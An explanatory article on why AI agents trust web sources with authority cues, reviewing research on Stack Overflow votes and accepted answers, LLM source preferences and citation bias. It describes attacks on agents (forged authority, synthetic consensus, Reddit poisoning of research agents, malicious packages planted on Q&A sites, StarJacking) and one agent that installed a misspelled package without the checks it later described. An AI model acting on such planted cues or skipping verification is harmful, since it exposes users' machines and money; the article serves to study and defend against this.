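# Authority cues and trust in AI agents: why agents follow advice from reputable-looking web sources

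## What does it mean for an AI agent to trust a web source?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as searching the web, reading a page, running a command or clicking, and then decides what to do next. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions and standing instructions. Companies offer agents for programming, shopping and research, and all of these read text that strangers wrote. Much of that text comes with authority cues, which are signs other than the content itself that a source deserves belief. Examples include a famous name in the address, a high vote count, or several other pages that agree. People rely on such cues all the time, mostly with good reason. Whether agents also rely on them, and how heavily, matters because outsiders can forge many of them.

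Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to get an old project running, and the build stops with an error that the agent cannot explain. The agent searches for the error message and finds a page on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. One answer has many upvotes and is marked as accepted, which means the person who asked the question indicated that it solved the problem. The answer recommends installing a small package. The agent installs the package without anyone inspecting it, and the error goes away.

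Current products can do every part of this. *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (2026), a blog guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes the first half: when Codex can't explain a build error from context, it can call its search tool and retrieve documentation or Stack Overflow answers. The second half is more dangerous because installing a Python package can run arbitrary code on the developer's machine, as *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) points out, and the agent installs it with the developer's permissions. This risk predates AI agents. A Stack Overflow user once recommended a malicious package as the solution to unrelated problems, and it was downloaded at least 264 times almost overnight, according to IT Brew's *Malicious Python packages advertised in Stack Overflow, report finds* (2024).

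Coding agents ordinarily consult web sources, but not often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had opted into logging. Web searches and page fetches made up 6,979 of about two million tool calls, or 0.3%, which is roughly two for every five sessions. Agents can also fetch pages with shell commands, which were counted separately. Web calls make up a larger share for shopping and research agents, since searching is most of their job.

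### What the model sees at each step

The loop begins with a query, which the model writes itself. No source has appeared yet, so there is no cue to weigh.

The search service then returns a ranked list. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, in which each result has an address, a title, a snippet (a short extract) and sometimes text from the page. The agent can read these, search again, or stop and answer. The address, which identifies the site, nearly always reaches the agent, but votes often do not. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, lists four fields for each result: address, title, age of the page, and the content in encrypted form. It lists no field for votes, acceptance or reputation, so those can reach the model only if they appear in the text.

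A web address alone can affect which sites an agent favours. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 agent models search for products, hotels and scholarly papers, then showed them the same result lists with addresses and source names hidden. The gap between favoured and disfavoured sites narrowed. It widened again when the researchers restored the information, and in nine of eleven models, restoring the address alone produced over 80% of the widening.

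Many systems search for pages and read them in separate steps. AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation for a tool from Amazon's cloud business, describes one operation that returns titles, addresses and snippets and another that retrieves the page. An agent that answers from snippets doesn't see the cues on the page itself. Sometimes a snippet is all the agent can get. Paywalls and blocks on automated readers limited about 30% of the ordinary results that Chen and colleagues stored for their experiments to snippet-level content.

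When the agent does fetch the page, converting it to text can remove cues. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a service that returns the page as text, cuts it off at a length the developer can set, and does not support pages that a browser has to assemble with JavaScript. On a Q&A page, the accepted mark is typically a coloured tick and the vote score a bare number, so a converter may drop the tick and leave the number without a label. (An agent that works from screenshots would see both.) According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), the fetch tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, trimmed large pages, passed them to a smaller, faster model, and returned only that model's summary. The main model would then learn of the votes only if the summary mentioned them. Newer versions of Anthropic's tools also let Claude write code that filters results before they enter its context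 window, the text it can read at one time, and this filtering can remove a cue before the model reads it.

The agent's last step is to give an answer or take an action. Answers usually include citations, which in OpenAI's search interface contain the source's address and title, so the user, too, learns the site's identity and little else. Some actions may need approval first. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code requires permission for most shell commands in manual mode, while in auto mode a classifier decides most of those prompts for the user. A user who approves the install sees a command containing a package name, and has to search for the advice that led to it.

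When a researcher tells a model in plain words that an answer has 400 votes and is marked as accepted, the model gets a cue that working agents may never receive, so the results may not apply to them.

### How a Q&A site produces its cues

On Stack Overflow and similar sites, registered users vote answers up or down, and the number beside an answer is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The person who asked the question can also accept one answer. Upvotes and acceptances earn points for the answer's author (on Stack Overflow, ten for an upvote and fifteen for an acceptance). The author's total, called reputation, appears beside their name on every post, including posts on unrelated subjects. Points also unlock privileges such as editing other people's answers. Moderators and experienced users close, correct or delete posts that break the rules, so the fact that an answer is still up is also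 a weak cue that it is reliable.

Each of these signs can reflect limited checking, or none. An answer is marked as accepted when one person judges that it worked on one machine, perhaps years ago. People can vote for an answer without running its code. Moderators mostly look for spam, abuse and duplicates, and don't have to test fixes. Whether these signs still correlate with correct advice is an empirical question. Stack Overflow, Reddit and Wikipedia consist largely of user-generated content, which ordinary users can post or edit, so experts can add corrections but marketers can also plant comments.

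### Four kinds of cue

The simplest authority cue is the source's identity, such as its name, web address or social media handle. A model can respond to this cue only if it recognises it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), a study of which sources models favour, found that models do not always connect a brand with its own social media handle, though they do better with its web address. The researchers note that someone could exploit this gap by crafting a deceptive identity.

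Credentials are facts about a source that count in its favour even with a reader who has never heard of it. The same study looked at follower counts, the age of a news outlet, and the H5-index, a citation score for publication venues. A Stack Overflow author's reputation points and the academic titles on a medical page are also credentials.

Endorsements, such as upvotes, an accepted mark or a favourable review, come from other people and apply to a particular item. Work on human credibility makes a distinction similar to the one between identity and endorsement. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which tests how models choose between conflicting sources, borrows two terms from the researchers Fogg and Tseng. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a source, and reputed credibility rests on what third parties report. Identity mainly affects presumed credibility. Votes and acceptance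 are closer to reputed credibility, though the third parties are usually anonymous.

To detect agreement among sources, an agent has to look beyond any single page and notice that several results recommend the same thing. That agreement is a good reason to trust the recommendation only if the results are independent. Chen and colleagues exploit this weakness with an attack they call synthetic consensus, in which one author's pages pose as an institution, a news outlet and a forum that all agree. Their forged-authority attack fakes the identity and credentials of a single result, so they can compare the two attacks.

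Real pages mix these kinds of cue. The answer in the opening case is on a known site and has an author with points, a vote count and a tick. If other sites have copied it, they also appear to agree with it. An experiment showing that agents follow such an answer does not by itself show which of these cues influenced them, if any did.

### Believing, recommending, acting

Nobody can read trust off a model directly, so researchers measure behaviour, and they measure at least three different behaviours under similar names.

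"Belief" is the least precise of the three terms when applied to a language model. In practice, it means which claim the model presents as true when sources conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* studies belief in this sense, using pairs of equally plausible facts so that only the source can influence the model's choice.

Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent's final answer, which is what reaches the user, recommends the attacker's product. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does or recommends what the attacker wanted. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, separately record whether the agent retrieved the altered page, whether the report cited it, and whether the report named the promoted product. A report can cite the page without naming the product, so a citation count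 is a poor measure of influence.

When an agent acts on a source, researchers can check the effects separately from what the agent writes. Bagmar and Saraf gave coding agents projects with doctored setup documents, then checked which packages had been installed on the machine, in which versions and from which index. An agent that installed the bad package and flagged it afterwards still failed, because the code had already run.

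These measures can give different results. Bagmar and Saraf describe an agent that installed a package with a misspelled name and, when they later asked whether it had verified the package, fully described the checks it had skipped. In the main test by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini recommended the attacker's product in only 0.8% of cases. But in a side test on add-on skills for agents, where endorsing a skill means issuing an install command, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated skills in 17 of 18 cases under synthetic consensus. The two tests also covered different subject matter, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of acting, but it does show that a low recommendation rate does not guarantee a low install rate.

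### False advice is not an order

Security work on agents has focused on prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in outside text to redirect an agent. The obvious defence is to train the agent not to obey instructions it finds on web pages, or to build that rule into the harness.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, uses two imaginary web pages selling airline tickets for £100 to show why the rule leaves a gap. One contains an order to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which a filter can look for. The other contains no order, only a promise of a 90% refund after three days. If the promise is true, the user would want to buy there, but if it is a lie, the user loses the money. The wording is the same in both cases, so the agent has to look for evidence elsewhere. Schlichtkrull still calls persuadability "a feature, not a bug", because an agent that nothing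 on the web could persuade would have no use for searching.

The Stack Overflow case is even more awkward because "install this package" is an imperative. But its author addressed it to anyone with that error, and the user sent the agent to find such advice. Taken literally, a rule against obeying outside instructions would forbid following any tutorial or installation guide. A more sensible reading forbids only departures from the user's task, but that would still allow the agent to install a harmful package that appears to fix the error.

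Authority bias is also different from sycophancy. A sycophantic model agrees with a claim because the user made it, whereas a model with authority bias gives a claim more weight than the evidence warrants because of who endorses it. If the developer writes "I'm fairly sure this package is the fix" and the agent agrees for that reason, it is being sycophantic. It shows authority bias if it finds the package on a web page and gives too much weight to the accepted-answer tick and the votes. A developer who pastes in a link to the accepted answer triggers both at once, and an experiment can separate them only by moving the same claim from the user's message to the page. Choosing one source over another when the content is the same is a source preference, and some source preferences are reasonable because sources differ in their record.

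### Too much weight on authority, or too little

If agents follow the planted answer, they may be giving too much credit to the votes, the tick and the site's name as signs of authority, or they may hardly consider authority and follow whatever text best fits the question.

Song and colleagues found that a source's identity affects which items agents choose. They took pairs of items that met the same requirements, one from a favoured site and one from a disfavoured site, and swapped the sites while leaving titles and content unchanged. In every model and domain they tested, agents chose the same text more often when it carried the favoured site's name, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

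In interviews for 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, two researchers who had planted text on Reddit explained why AI systems repeated it. Harold Triedman said that many AI search systems use similarity to the query as a stand-in for accuracy, and Tingwei Zhang said that a random Reddit comment and a government article are "treated almost the same by the LLMs". However, their results could also mean that agents repeat a planted comment because it is on Reddit, rather than because it matches the question.

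The two findings are less opposed than they look. Song and colleagues made models choose between near-equal items, where even a slight preference for one source can determine the choice. A planted comment about an obscure product may face no competing claim, in which case a slight preference between sources has no effect. Models may also judge credibility only roughly. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a set of artificial websites for testing agents, left out sites of middling credibility because models in pilot runs struggled to tell them from good and bad ones. A Q&A site where anyone can post, and where much of the advice is good, probably belongs in that middle group.

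Authority can also affect what an agent sees before the model reads anything. Search engines rank results by their own standards, and site moderators remove some of the bad content. Triedman told 404 Media that language models in effect rely on that outside moderation to determine what to trust. An agent could therefore appear to defer to reputable sites without evaluating the sources itself.

If agents overrate the accepted mark on an answer, hiding it should make them safer. If they ignore the mark, hiding it will change nothing, and it may be better to make them consider who wrote the answer. A clean test would move the mark from one answer to another without changing the wording, then reword an answer to match the query without moving the mark, and see which change affects what the agent installs.

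## Do votes, accepted answers and reputation mark correct advice?

A mark such as the accepted-answer tick is useful to the extent that good answers have it more often than bad ones. Suppose that 60% of the answers on a site are good, and that 70% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones have the mark. Out of 100 answers, 42 of the 60 good ones and 12 of the 40 bad ones would have it. A reader who picks a marked answer would then get a good one 42 times out of 54, or about 78% of the time, compared with 60% for an answer picked at random.

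The same calculation is easier to reuse with odds. The odds of a good answer start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The mark is 70/30, or 2.33, times as common on good answers as on bad ones. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.33 gives odds of 3.5, which is 78% again. Statisticians call the multiplier a likelihood ratio, and a mark with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds. The figures here are invented, but research on Stack Overflow and other Stack Exchange sites gives some idea of the real ones.

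### Votes and acceptance often disagree

Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, analysed five million posts and 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. The correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both signs followed quality closely they would also follow each other, so at least one of them is probably a poor guide. (Part of the gap may have a duller cause: a mediocre answer to a popular question can collect more votes than an excellent answer to an obscure one.)

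Burghardt and colleagues modelled votes and acceptances using the features each answer had just before each choice. The reputation of an answer's author mattered little. The answer's position on the page and its share of the thread's words mattered most, and these superficial features predicted choices better as the number of answers grew. Askers relied on them more than voters did, perhaps because only voters must first earn some reputation on the site. The researchers conclude that a high score may be a better standard of quality than acceptance, which many earlier studies had used.

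Voters also follow the asker. Their preference for the accepted answer was usually stronger after the tick appeared, especially in threads with many answers. They tended to prefer that answer even before the asker had chosen it, so acceptance does reflect something that other people can see. But votes cast after the tick partly copy the asker's opinion, and a reader who treats votes and acceptance as independent evidence will be overconfident. In the invented example, a second independent mark of the same strength would raise the chance of a good answer from 78% to 89%, while a second mark that only follows the first would leave it at 78%.

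These data are observational, so they can't fully separate habit from quality. Long answers near the top may be there because they are good, and people who vote late may differ from people who vote early.

A missing tick is also weak evidence that an answer is wrong. *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites* (Calefato, Lanubile and Novielli, 2019) reports that about half of Stack Overflow questions have no accepted answer. Most of those questions did have answers, and askers, especially novices, often forget to mark one that worked. Good answers that arrive late are similarly short of votes, because earlier answers are already at the top and keep collecting them.

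A more direct test is to have people judge answers without seeing any of the cues. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026), which found no substantial evidence that askers favour answers by men, included this test as a side check. Paid online raters with IT-related jobs saw a question and two answers, without votes, ticks or author details, and chose the best answer. Across 184 questions, the accepted answer matched the raters' choice 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tick therefore raised the odds that an answer was the raters' choice from 1 to 1 to about 2 to 1. That is close to the ratio in the invented example, at least if the raters' choice counts as the good answer.

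LLaMA-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, matched the raters 76% of the time from the text alone. This suggests that an agent might do better by reading the answers than by looking for the tick, but the comparison is loose. The researchers ran the model three times with the answers shuffled and kept only the 104 questions on which it chose consistently. The questions they dropped were presumably harder. With samples this small, each percentage has a margin of error of seven or eight points. Four other models scored between 54% and 68%.

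The sample was also narrow. Amendola and colleagues used only questions with exactly two answers, one by a man and one by a woman according to software that inferred gender from names, and capped questions and answers at 1,000 characters. The raters often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were asked to judge the text, not to run the code.

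### Advice that works but isn't safe

Askers usually accept an answer because it made their error go away, and some of the easiest ways to do that involve switching off a safety check.

In *Secure Coding Practices in Java*, Meng and colleagues (2018) repeatedly found insecure advice among the accepted answers in Stack Overflow threads about Java security. In all five threads about programs that failed because of a standard protection against forged web requests, the accepted answer was to turn the protection off. One asker reported that this had solved the issue and added, "I have no idea why it was enabled by default". In nine of ten threads about encrypted connections, the asker accepted code that skips checking the other party's identity, which allows an attacker to intercept and read the traffic.

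Reputation didn't reliably mark correct advice in these threads. In one, the asker accepted an insecure suggestion from a user with 55,600 points over a correct fix from a user with 29,000. In another, a user with no reputation warned that trusting every certificate was very dangerous, and a user with 6,300 points replied condescendingly. Meng and colleagues call acceptance, votes and reputation misleading indicators. They base this on 17 threads with a combined 622,922 views. They infer that some viewers used the bad code, but did not observe anyone doing so.

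In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) labelled 1,429 answers containing Java security code, using fixed rules such as whether the code relied on a broken encryption method. They found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones. Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, so acceptance barely changed the odds that an answer was secure. About 55% of all the answers were secure, the same share as among accepted answers.

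Scores were no better at distinguishing secure answers from insecure ones. The insecure answers had a higher average score (14 against 5), but a few very popular answers can pull up an average, and a rank-based test found no significant difference (p = 0.97).

Reputation looks like a slightly better guide to secure answers than Chen, Fischer and colleagues conclude. Stack Overflow gives the title "trusted user" to people with at least 20,000 points. Trusted users wrote 208 of the answers, and 71 of those, or 34%, were insecure. That is a bad record for people with such a title, but it is better than the 45% for the whole sample. A trusted author was about 1.6 times as common among secure answers as among insecure ones. The researchers suggest that the cue is weak because people can earn their points in subjects other than security.

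Repetition is also an unreliable sign of correct advice. The researchers grouped near-identical pieces of code, and the insecure groups were slightly larger on average than the secure ones. The largest insecure group had 32 answers with code that disables connection checks, and askers had accepted 13 of them. One of the 32 warned against using the code in a real product, six had a comment pointing out the danger, and the other 25 had no warning. An agent that treated these answers as independent sources would find overwhelming agreement on insecure code. As far as the researchers could tell, no attacker was involved. People had reused code to answer similar questions, which the points system rewards.

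An answer can also keep its votes or accepted mark after its advice becomes outdated. In one 2011 thread, the accepted answer recommended an encryption method that is no longer safe. Commenters pointed out the weakness, but a secure answer arrived two years later, after the asker had already accepted the other one.

The sample covers only Java security code that appeared on the site at least twice, and it leans towards heavily viewed answers, so the near-zero value of the accepted-answer tick may not carry over to ordinary programming questions. Someone who tries a wrong answer about sorting a list will usually see it fail, but insecure code can run for years without visible problems, so people who accept it or vote for it have little chance to notice the flaw.

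Such code does reach finished products. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) scanned 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. At least one snippet was insecure in 97.9% of those apps. The researchers labelled the snippets with a trained classifier, so some labels will be wrong. Finding the code in an app also doesn't show why the developer chose it, which may have been because the answer was marked as accepted or because the code was the first they found that compiled.

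### How much people follow the numbers

Experiments on human readers are less clear than one might expect, given how prominently sites display their vote counts.

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts. They rotated the order of the posts and showed upvote and comment counts to only some participants. Displaying the counts had no detectable effect on which posts people chose to read further, or on how trustworthy they found them. But moving a post from the top of the feed to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would choose it by about 40%. Fewer than one in twenty participants named position as a reason for their choices.

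All the posts came from the top ten of a trending feed, so they were already popular, and a difference between two large numbers may not mean much to a reader. Participants were also choosing what to read out of interest rather than to solve a technical problem.

In a second experiment, closer to the coding case, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) built imitation Stack Overflow threads and asked 91 people, many of them students, to rate how helpful three answers to each question were. One group saw answers with scores of 10, 3 and 0, and the other saw no scores. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts* reports that neither the scores nor the order of the answers significantly changed the ratings. Explanatory comments inside the code raised them, and the most detailed kind added more than a point on a seven-point scale.

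However, Figl and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by van der Linden and colleagues (2020) in which scores and acceptance did influence which code snippets developers selected, whether secure or insecure. Different tasks may explain the conflicting results. Figl's participants had to read and rate every answer, and all the answers worked. A developer who has to pick one answer can save effort by relying on the score.

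Votes can influence even people who ignore the scores, through the order of the answers. Stack Overflow sorts answers by score, and Burghardt and colleagues found that position was one of the two strongest predictors of which answer people choose. Hiding the scores but keeping the order therefore removes only part of the votes' influence. An agent that reads the page as plain text also gets the highest-scoring answer first, but separate experiments are needed to establish whether language models respond to position or to popularity figures.

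### Forged and borrowed credibility

The bad answers discussed so far were honest mistakes. Attackers can also exploit authority cues, and they often don't need to forge them because they can use credibility that already exists.

In May 2024, a Stack Overflow account about two days old recommended the malicious package mentioned earlier under at least three unrelated requests for debugging help. The security company Sonatype found the package and described it in *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign* (2024). The attacker had uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry from which Python developers install most of their packages. The attacker presented it as a tool for managing APIs, but it installed Windows programs that could spy on the user and steal browser data and cryptocurrency.

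Sonatype reports no fake votes or accepted-answer marks. An account that new would have had almost no reputation either. The posts' only authority came from appearing on Stack Overflow, under questions from people who wanted a fix. The download count includes everyone who downloaded the package, whether or not they had seen the posts, so the number of victims is unclear. Stack Overflow removed the posts, according to SC Media's *Stack Overflow exploited to distribute cryptostealer spreading PyPI package*.

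*StackExchange Abused to Spread Malicious Python Package That Drains Victims' Crypto Wallets*, by Gelb and Zornstein, describes a more elaborate attack from the same summer. It targeted users of a cryptocurrency platform that had no official Python package. The attacker published one under the platform's name and made it install a second package, which was harmless at first. About a week later, the attacker added malware to the second package. The attacker then found a popular Stack Exchange thread on the subject, with thousands of views, and posted a detailed and apparently helpful answer that referred to the package. One victim lost everything in a cryptocurrency wallet. On another victim's computer, the built-in virus scanner had just reported no problems.

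A reader who judged the answer's text instead of its accepted-answer tick might have caught the first attack, because the advice had nothing to do with the question. That reader would probably have missed the second, because the answer was relevant and well written, and the danger was in a package that the reader couldn't see from the page.

Many developers also look at a project's stars on GitHub as a sign of popularity. GitHub is the main site for sharing code, and any user can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. PyPI's *Malware Distribution and Domain Abuse* (2024) describes an attacker who filled in a malicious package's details with links to the GitHub account behind a popular, unrelated package. This technique, known as StarJacking, makes a new package look established without fake stars. PyPI also urges readers to be careful when someone they don't know well recommends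 installing something, and most answers on a Q&A site come from people the reader doesn't know.

GitHub also has about six million suspected fake stars, according to He et al. (2026), who connect them with spam and malware. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, cites that work as a reason to distrust stars, but argues that they would be a poor guide even if all were genuine. Seddik studied skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that coding agents run with their user's permissions, and traced how developers copied them between GitHub projects. Stars were almost useless for identifying the projects from which others copied. Using data up to April 2026, Seddik simulated safety reviews of two sets of 100 projects. Reviewing the most-starred projects would have prevented 0.5% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, while reviewing those that a statistical model picked as likely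 sources would have prevented 14.9%. A skill counts as high-risk if it can do dangerous things, such as run bundled programs, whether or not anyone wrote it with bad intent.

Forgery can make the mark useless even if no good answer loses it. On the invented site, 42 of the 60 good answers and 12 of the 40 bad ones have the mark. If attackers obtain it for 16 more bad answers, 28 of the 40 will have it, which is 70%, the same rate as among good answers. Of the 70 marked answers, 42 are then good. That is 60%, the same as the share of good answers on the whole site, so the mark no longer helps a reader pick out good answers.

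An attacker can target a single question without corrupting the whole site. If the question is obscure and has only one answer, how reliably a mark indicates correct advice depends on how hard the mark is to get there. Acceptance takes one click from one account. A high score should be harder to fake because it takes many accounts that have each earned the right to vote. A long record of useful answers should be harder still, unless the attacker takes over an account that already has one.

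### When following the crowd makes sense

Relying on votes, accepted answers or reputation is reasonable if they separate good answers from bad ones in that subject and faking them isn't worth an attacker's effort. It also helps if mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. A question about formatting dates meets these conditions fairly well, because nobody profits much from a wrong answer and a developer who tries one will soon see the wrong date. If the developer doesn't have time to test three answers, it makes sense to start with the one that has the most votes.

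An agent often needs the votes less than a person does, because it can try a fix, rerun the build and see whether the error has gone. Acceptance mostly shows that a fix worked for the person who asked, while the agent can test whether it works on the machine it is using. The test doesn't show that the fix is safe, but the Java evidence suggests that acceptance doesn't either.

Safety needs separate treatment because the sums above treat all bad answers alike, and an unsafe answer can do far more harm than an ordinary bad one. Suppose that a good answer saves a developer one hour and an ordinary bad one wastes an hour. If 78% of marked answers are good, following them saves a little over half an hour on average. Now suppose that one marked answer in 1,000 installs malware, which takes 1,000 hours, or about half a working year, to clean up. This adds an average loss of one hour per answer followed,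 so the half-hour gain becomes a loss of nearly half an hour, even though the chance of getting a good answer is still about 78%. Under these assumptions, following marked answers loses time on average once more than about one in 1,800 is malicious.

A check can be worth making well before that point. If ten minutes spent looking into a package's history and author would reliably expose a malicious one, the check would be worth making as soon as more than one answer in 6,000 is malicious. Real checks miss things, as the clean virus scan in the cryptocurrency case showed, and nobody has a good figure for how many recommended packages are malicious. Still, a reader has good reason to refuse 78% odds on an install command, even if they would accept them on a date format.

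## Which sources and credentials do language models favour?

Language models favour some sources over others when the content is the same. The evidence is strongest for names and web addresses, mixed for credentials such as follower counts, and thin for votes and ticks on Q&A sites.

### The same text under different names

Khan and colleagues tested the source preferences of twelve models from six providers in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* The sources were news outlets, research journals and conferences, and online shops. In a direct test, they named two sources and asked the model which was better, for instance which had higher journalistic standards. In an indirect test, they showed the model two texts with the same meaning but different source labels and asked which text was better. They compared every pair of sources and controlled for the order of the options. A source's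 score was the share of comparisons it won, so a model that judged only the content would give every source about 50%.

The larger models, such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Microsoft's Phi-4, strongly preferred some sources over others, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models had much weaker preferences. Models with strong preferences mostly ranked the sources in a similar order. Preferences were stronger among news outlets than among journals or shops.

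Asking an agent which sites it trusts is a poor way to predict which ones it will follow. When models were asked directly, their answers overstated how strong their preferences were, and the match between the rankings from their answers and from their choices varied widely across models and types of source.

A name's influence also depended on the subject. When models recommended papers for a seminar, they chose the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about health, but only 19% of the time if they were about computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. It is sensible to take expertise into account, but the models also made some odd choices. For papers on computational linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine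 translation. Khan and colleagues didn't test Q&A sites, but if the same pattern holds for programming sites, Stack Overflow's name should count for more on a build error than on a medical question.

The researchers also tested the models on real news, using 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. For each event, the model chose one of three articles. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Showing or swapping the names changed the choices substantially. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when these appeared under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Part of the apparent political preference for certain stories is therefore a preference for certain outlets, and telling the models not to favour any source did little to remove it.

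These models are small or old by current standards. The largest with a published size has 14.7 billion parameters, and the two from OpenAI are the smaller versions of a model from early 2025. Since preferences tended to be stronger in larger models, the results may understate how strongly names influence current models.

### When a name beats a better item

Song and colleagues tested newer models, several from 2026, on searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers, and let the agents choose from real results. Real results differ in quality as well as source. To separate the two, the researchers had a language model that couldn't see the sources record which of the user's requirements each result met. They then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements. They also showed each list several times, rotating it so that every item appeared once in every position.

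In each comparison, the agent could select only the first item, only the second, or both or neither, which counted as a tie. From these outcomes, the researchers estimated a rating *r* for each site, where an average site has a rating of 1. When a site competes with an average one, the chances that the agent selects only its item, selects only the other item, or produces a tie are in the proportions *r* : 1 : *ν*√*r*. The number *ν* reflects how common ties are. The site's preference score is the first chance minus the second:

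(*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1 + *ν*√*r*)

For example, if *r* and *ν* are both 2, the score is 1/5.83, or about 0.17. The agent would then select that site's items 17 percentage points more often than an average site's.

Song and colleagues report these scores for the four most common sites in each of the three domains. Across 12 models, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and site showed a statistically significant preference for or against the site. The median score was +15 points for favoured sites and −18 for disfavoured ones. The models mostly agreed on which sites they favoured and disfavoured, but the reasons aren't obvious. All 12 favoured Walmart, while only two favoured Target, which is also a general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, and half disfavoured Expedia.

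The researchers then compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, counting cases where the agent selected exactly one. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the typical agent selected the worse item 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral. A disfavoured site hurt the better item more than a favoured site helped the worse one.

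The site's name may explain only part of the gap between 68% and 2%. A favoured site may also have clearer descriptions, or its items may be better in ways that the list of requirements doesn't cover. When Song and colleagues swapped only the site labels, the label affected the choice, but the items in each pair met the same requirements. Nobody has yet shown how often a label alone makes an agent choose the worse item.

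### Follower counts, age and citation scores

Khan and colleagues also replaced the sources' names with facts about them, to see whether models favoured stronger credentials. The H5-index of a journal or conference had the most consistent effect. It is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the publication's papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. Models consistently favoured higher scores, both when asked directly and when choosing between papers.

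Some models favoured news outlets with more social media followers, while others favoured those with fewer. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to prefer fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high counts when choosing between articles. The effect of an outlet's age also depended on whether the researchers gave its founding year or the number of years since then.

The researchers call some of these preferences irrational. That is fair for age, because the two wordings carry the same information. It is less clear for follower counts, since a popular outlet doesn't necessarily have high journalistic standards and neither more nor fewer followers is obviously better. The H5-index is easier to use because it was designed to compare the kind of publication the model is judging. Stack Overflow reputation points share some features with both follower counts and the H5-index, so it is hard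 to predict how a model would treat them.

### Citations attached to a claim

Citations also lend claims authority. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built a test called AuthorityBench from true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They attached a real or invented citation to each claim, giving an author, a publication and a year. They compared the models' error rates with and without citations, using another language model to judge the answers. The full set has 220,564 prompts, but four of the seven models answered only a sample of 15,000.

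Adding any citation raised the error rate in all seven models, averaged over true and false claims. The increase came mainly from true claims, where an invented citation raised errors by 3 to 22 percentage points and a real citation also raised them in six of the seven models. On false claims, invented citations led to more errors in three models, fewer in three others, and no clear difference in the seventh.

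Khurana and colleagues interpret the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning "under authority pressure". For Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, a better explanation seems to be that a citation made them more likely to reject any claim, true or false. Their errors on true claims increased the most, by 15 to 22 points, and they were the only models that made fewer errors on false claims. If they had deferred to citations, they would have done better on true claims and worse on false ones.

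A publication's prestige had little effect on error rates. The researchers sorted 480 publications into four tiers of prestige, and the rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers, with no steady trend from low to high. They tested this only with invented citations, so prestige might matter more when the citation is real. The wording around the citation had a larger effect. In most models, opening with "According to" and the source was among the most harmful formats, while giving just an author and year was usually the least harmful.

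Different methods may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding by Khan and colleagues that models strongly favour certain journals. Khan and colleagues made models choose between two texts that differed only in their source, while Khurana and colleagues presented one claim at a time, which the model could compare with what it already knew. Half of the citations that Khurana and colleagues invented also came from a different field than the claim, which would have weakened any effect of prestige if models value a medical journal mainly on medical questions. A famous name could therefore help an answer beat a similar one without making a model believe a claim it would otherwise reject.

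### Is relevance more important than credibility?

Earlier work suggested that models paid little attention to credibility. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which answer it gave. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its comparisons in which the model agreed with it.

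The researchers then edited the paragraphs to see what would raise their win rates. Adding scientific references or making the style more objective made little difference or lowered the rate. The rate rose substantially when they added a line at the top saying that the text was about the question, even though the line contained no evidence. Wan and colleagues concluded that models relied too much on relevance and largely ignored features that people use to judge credibility.

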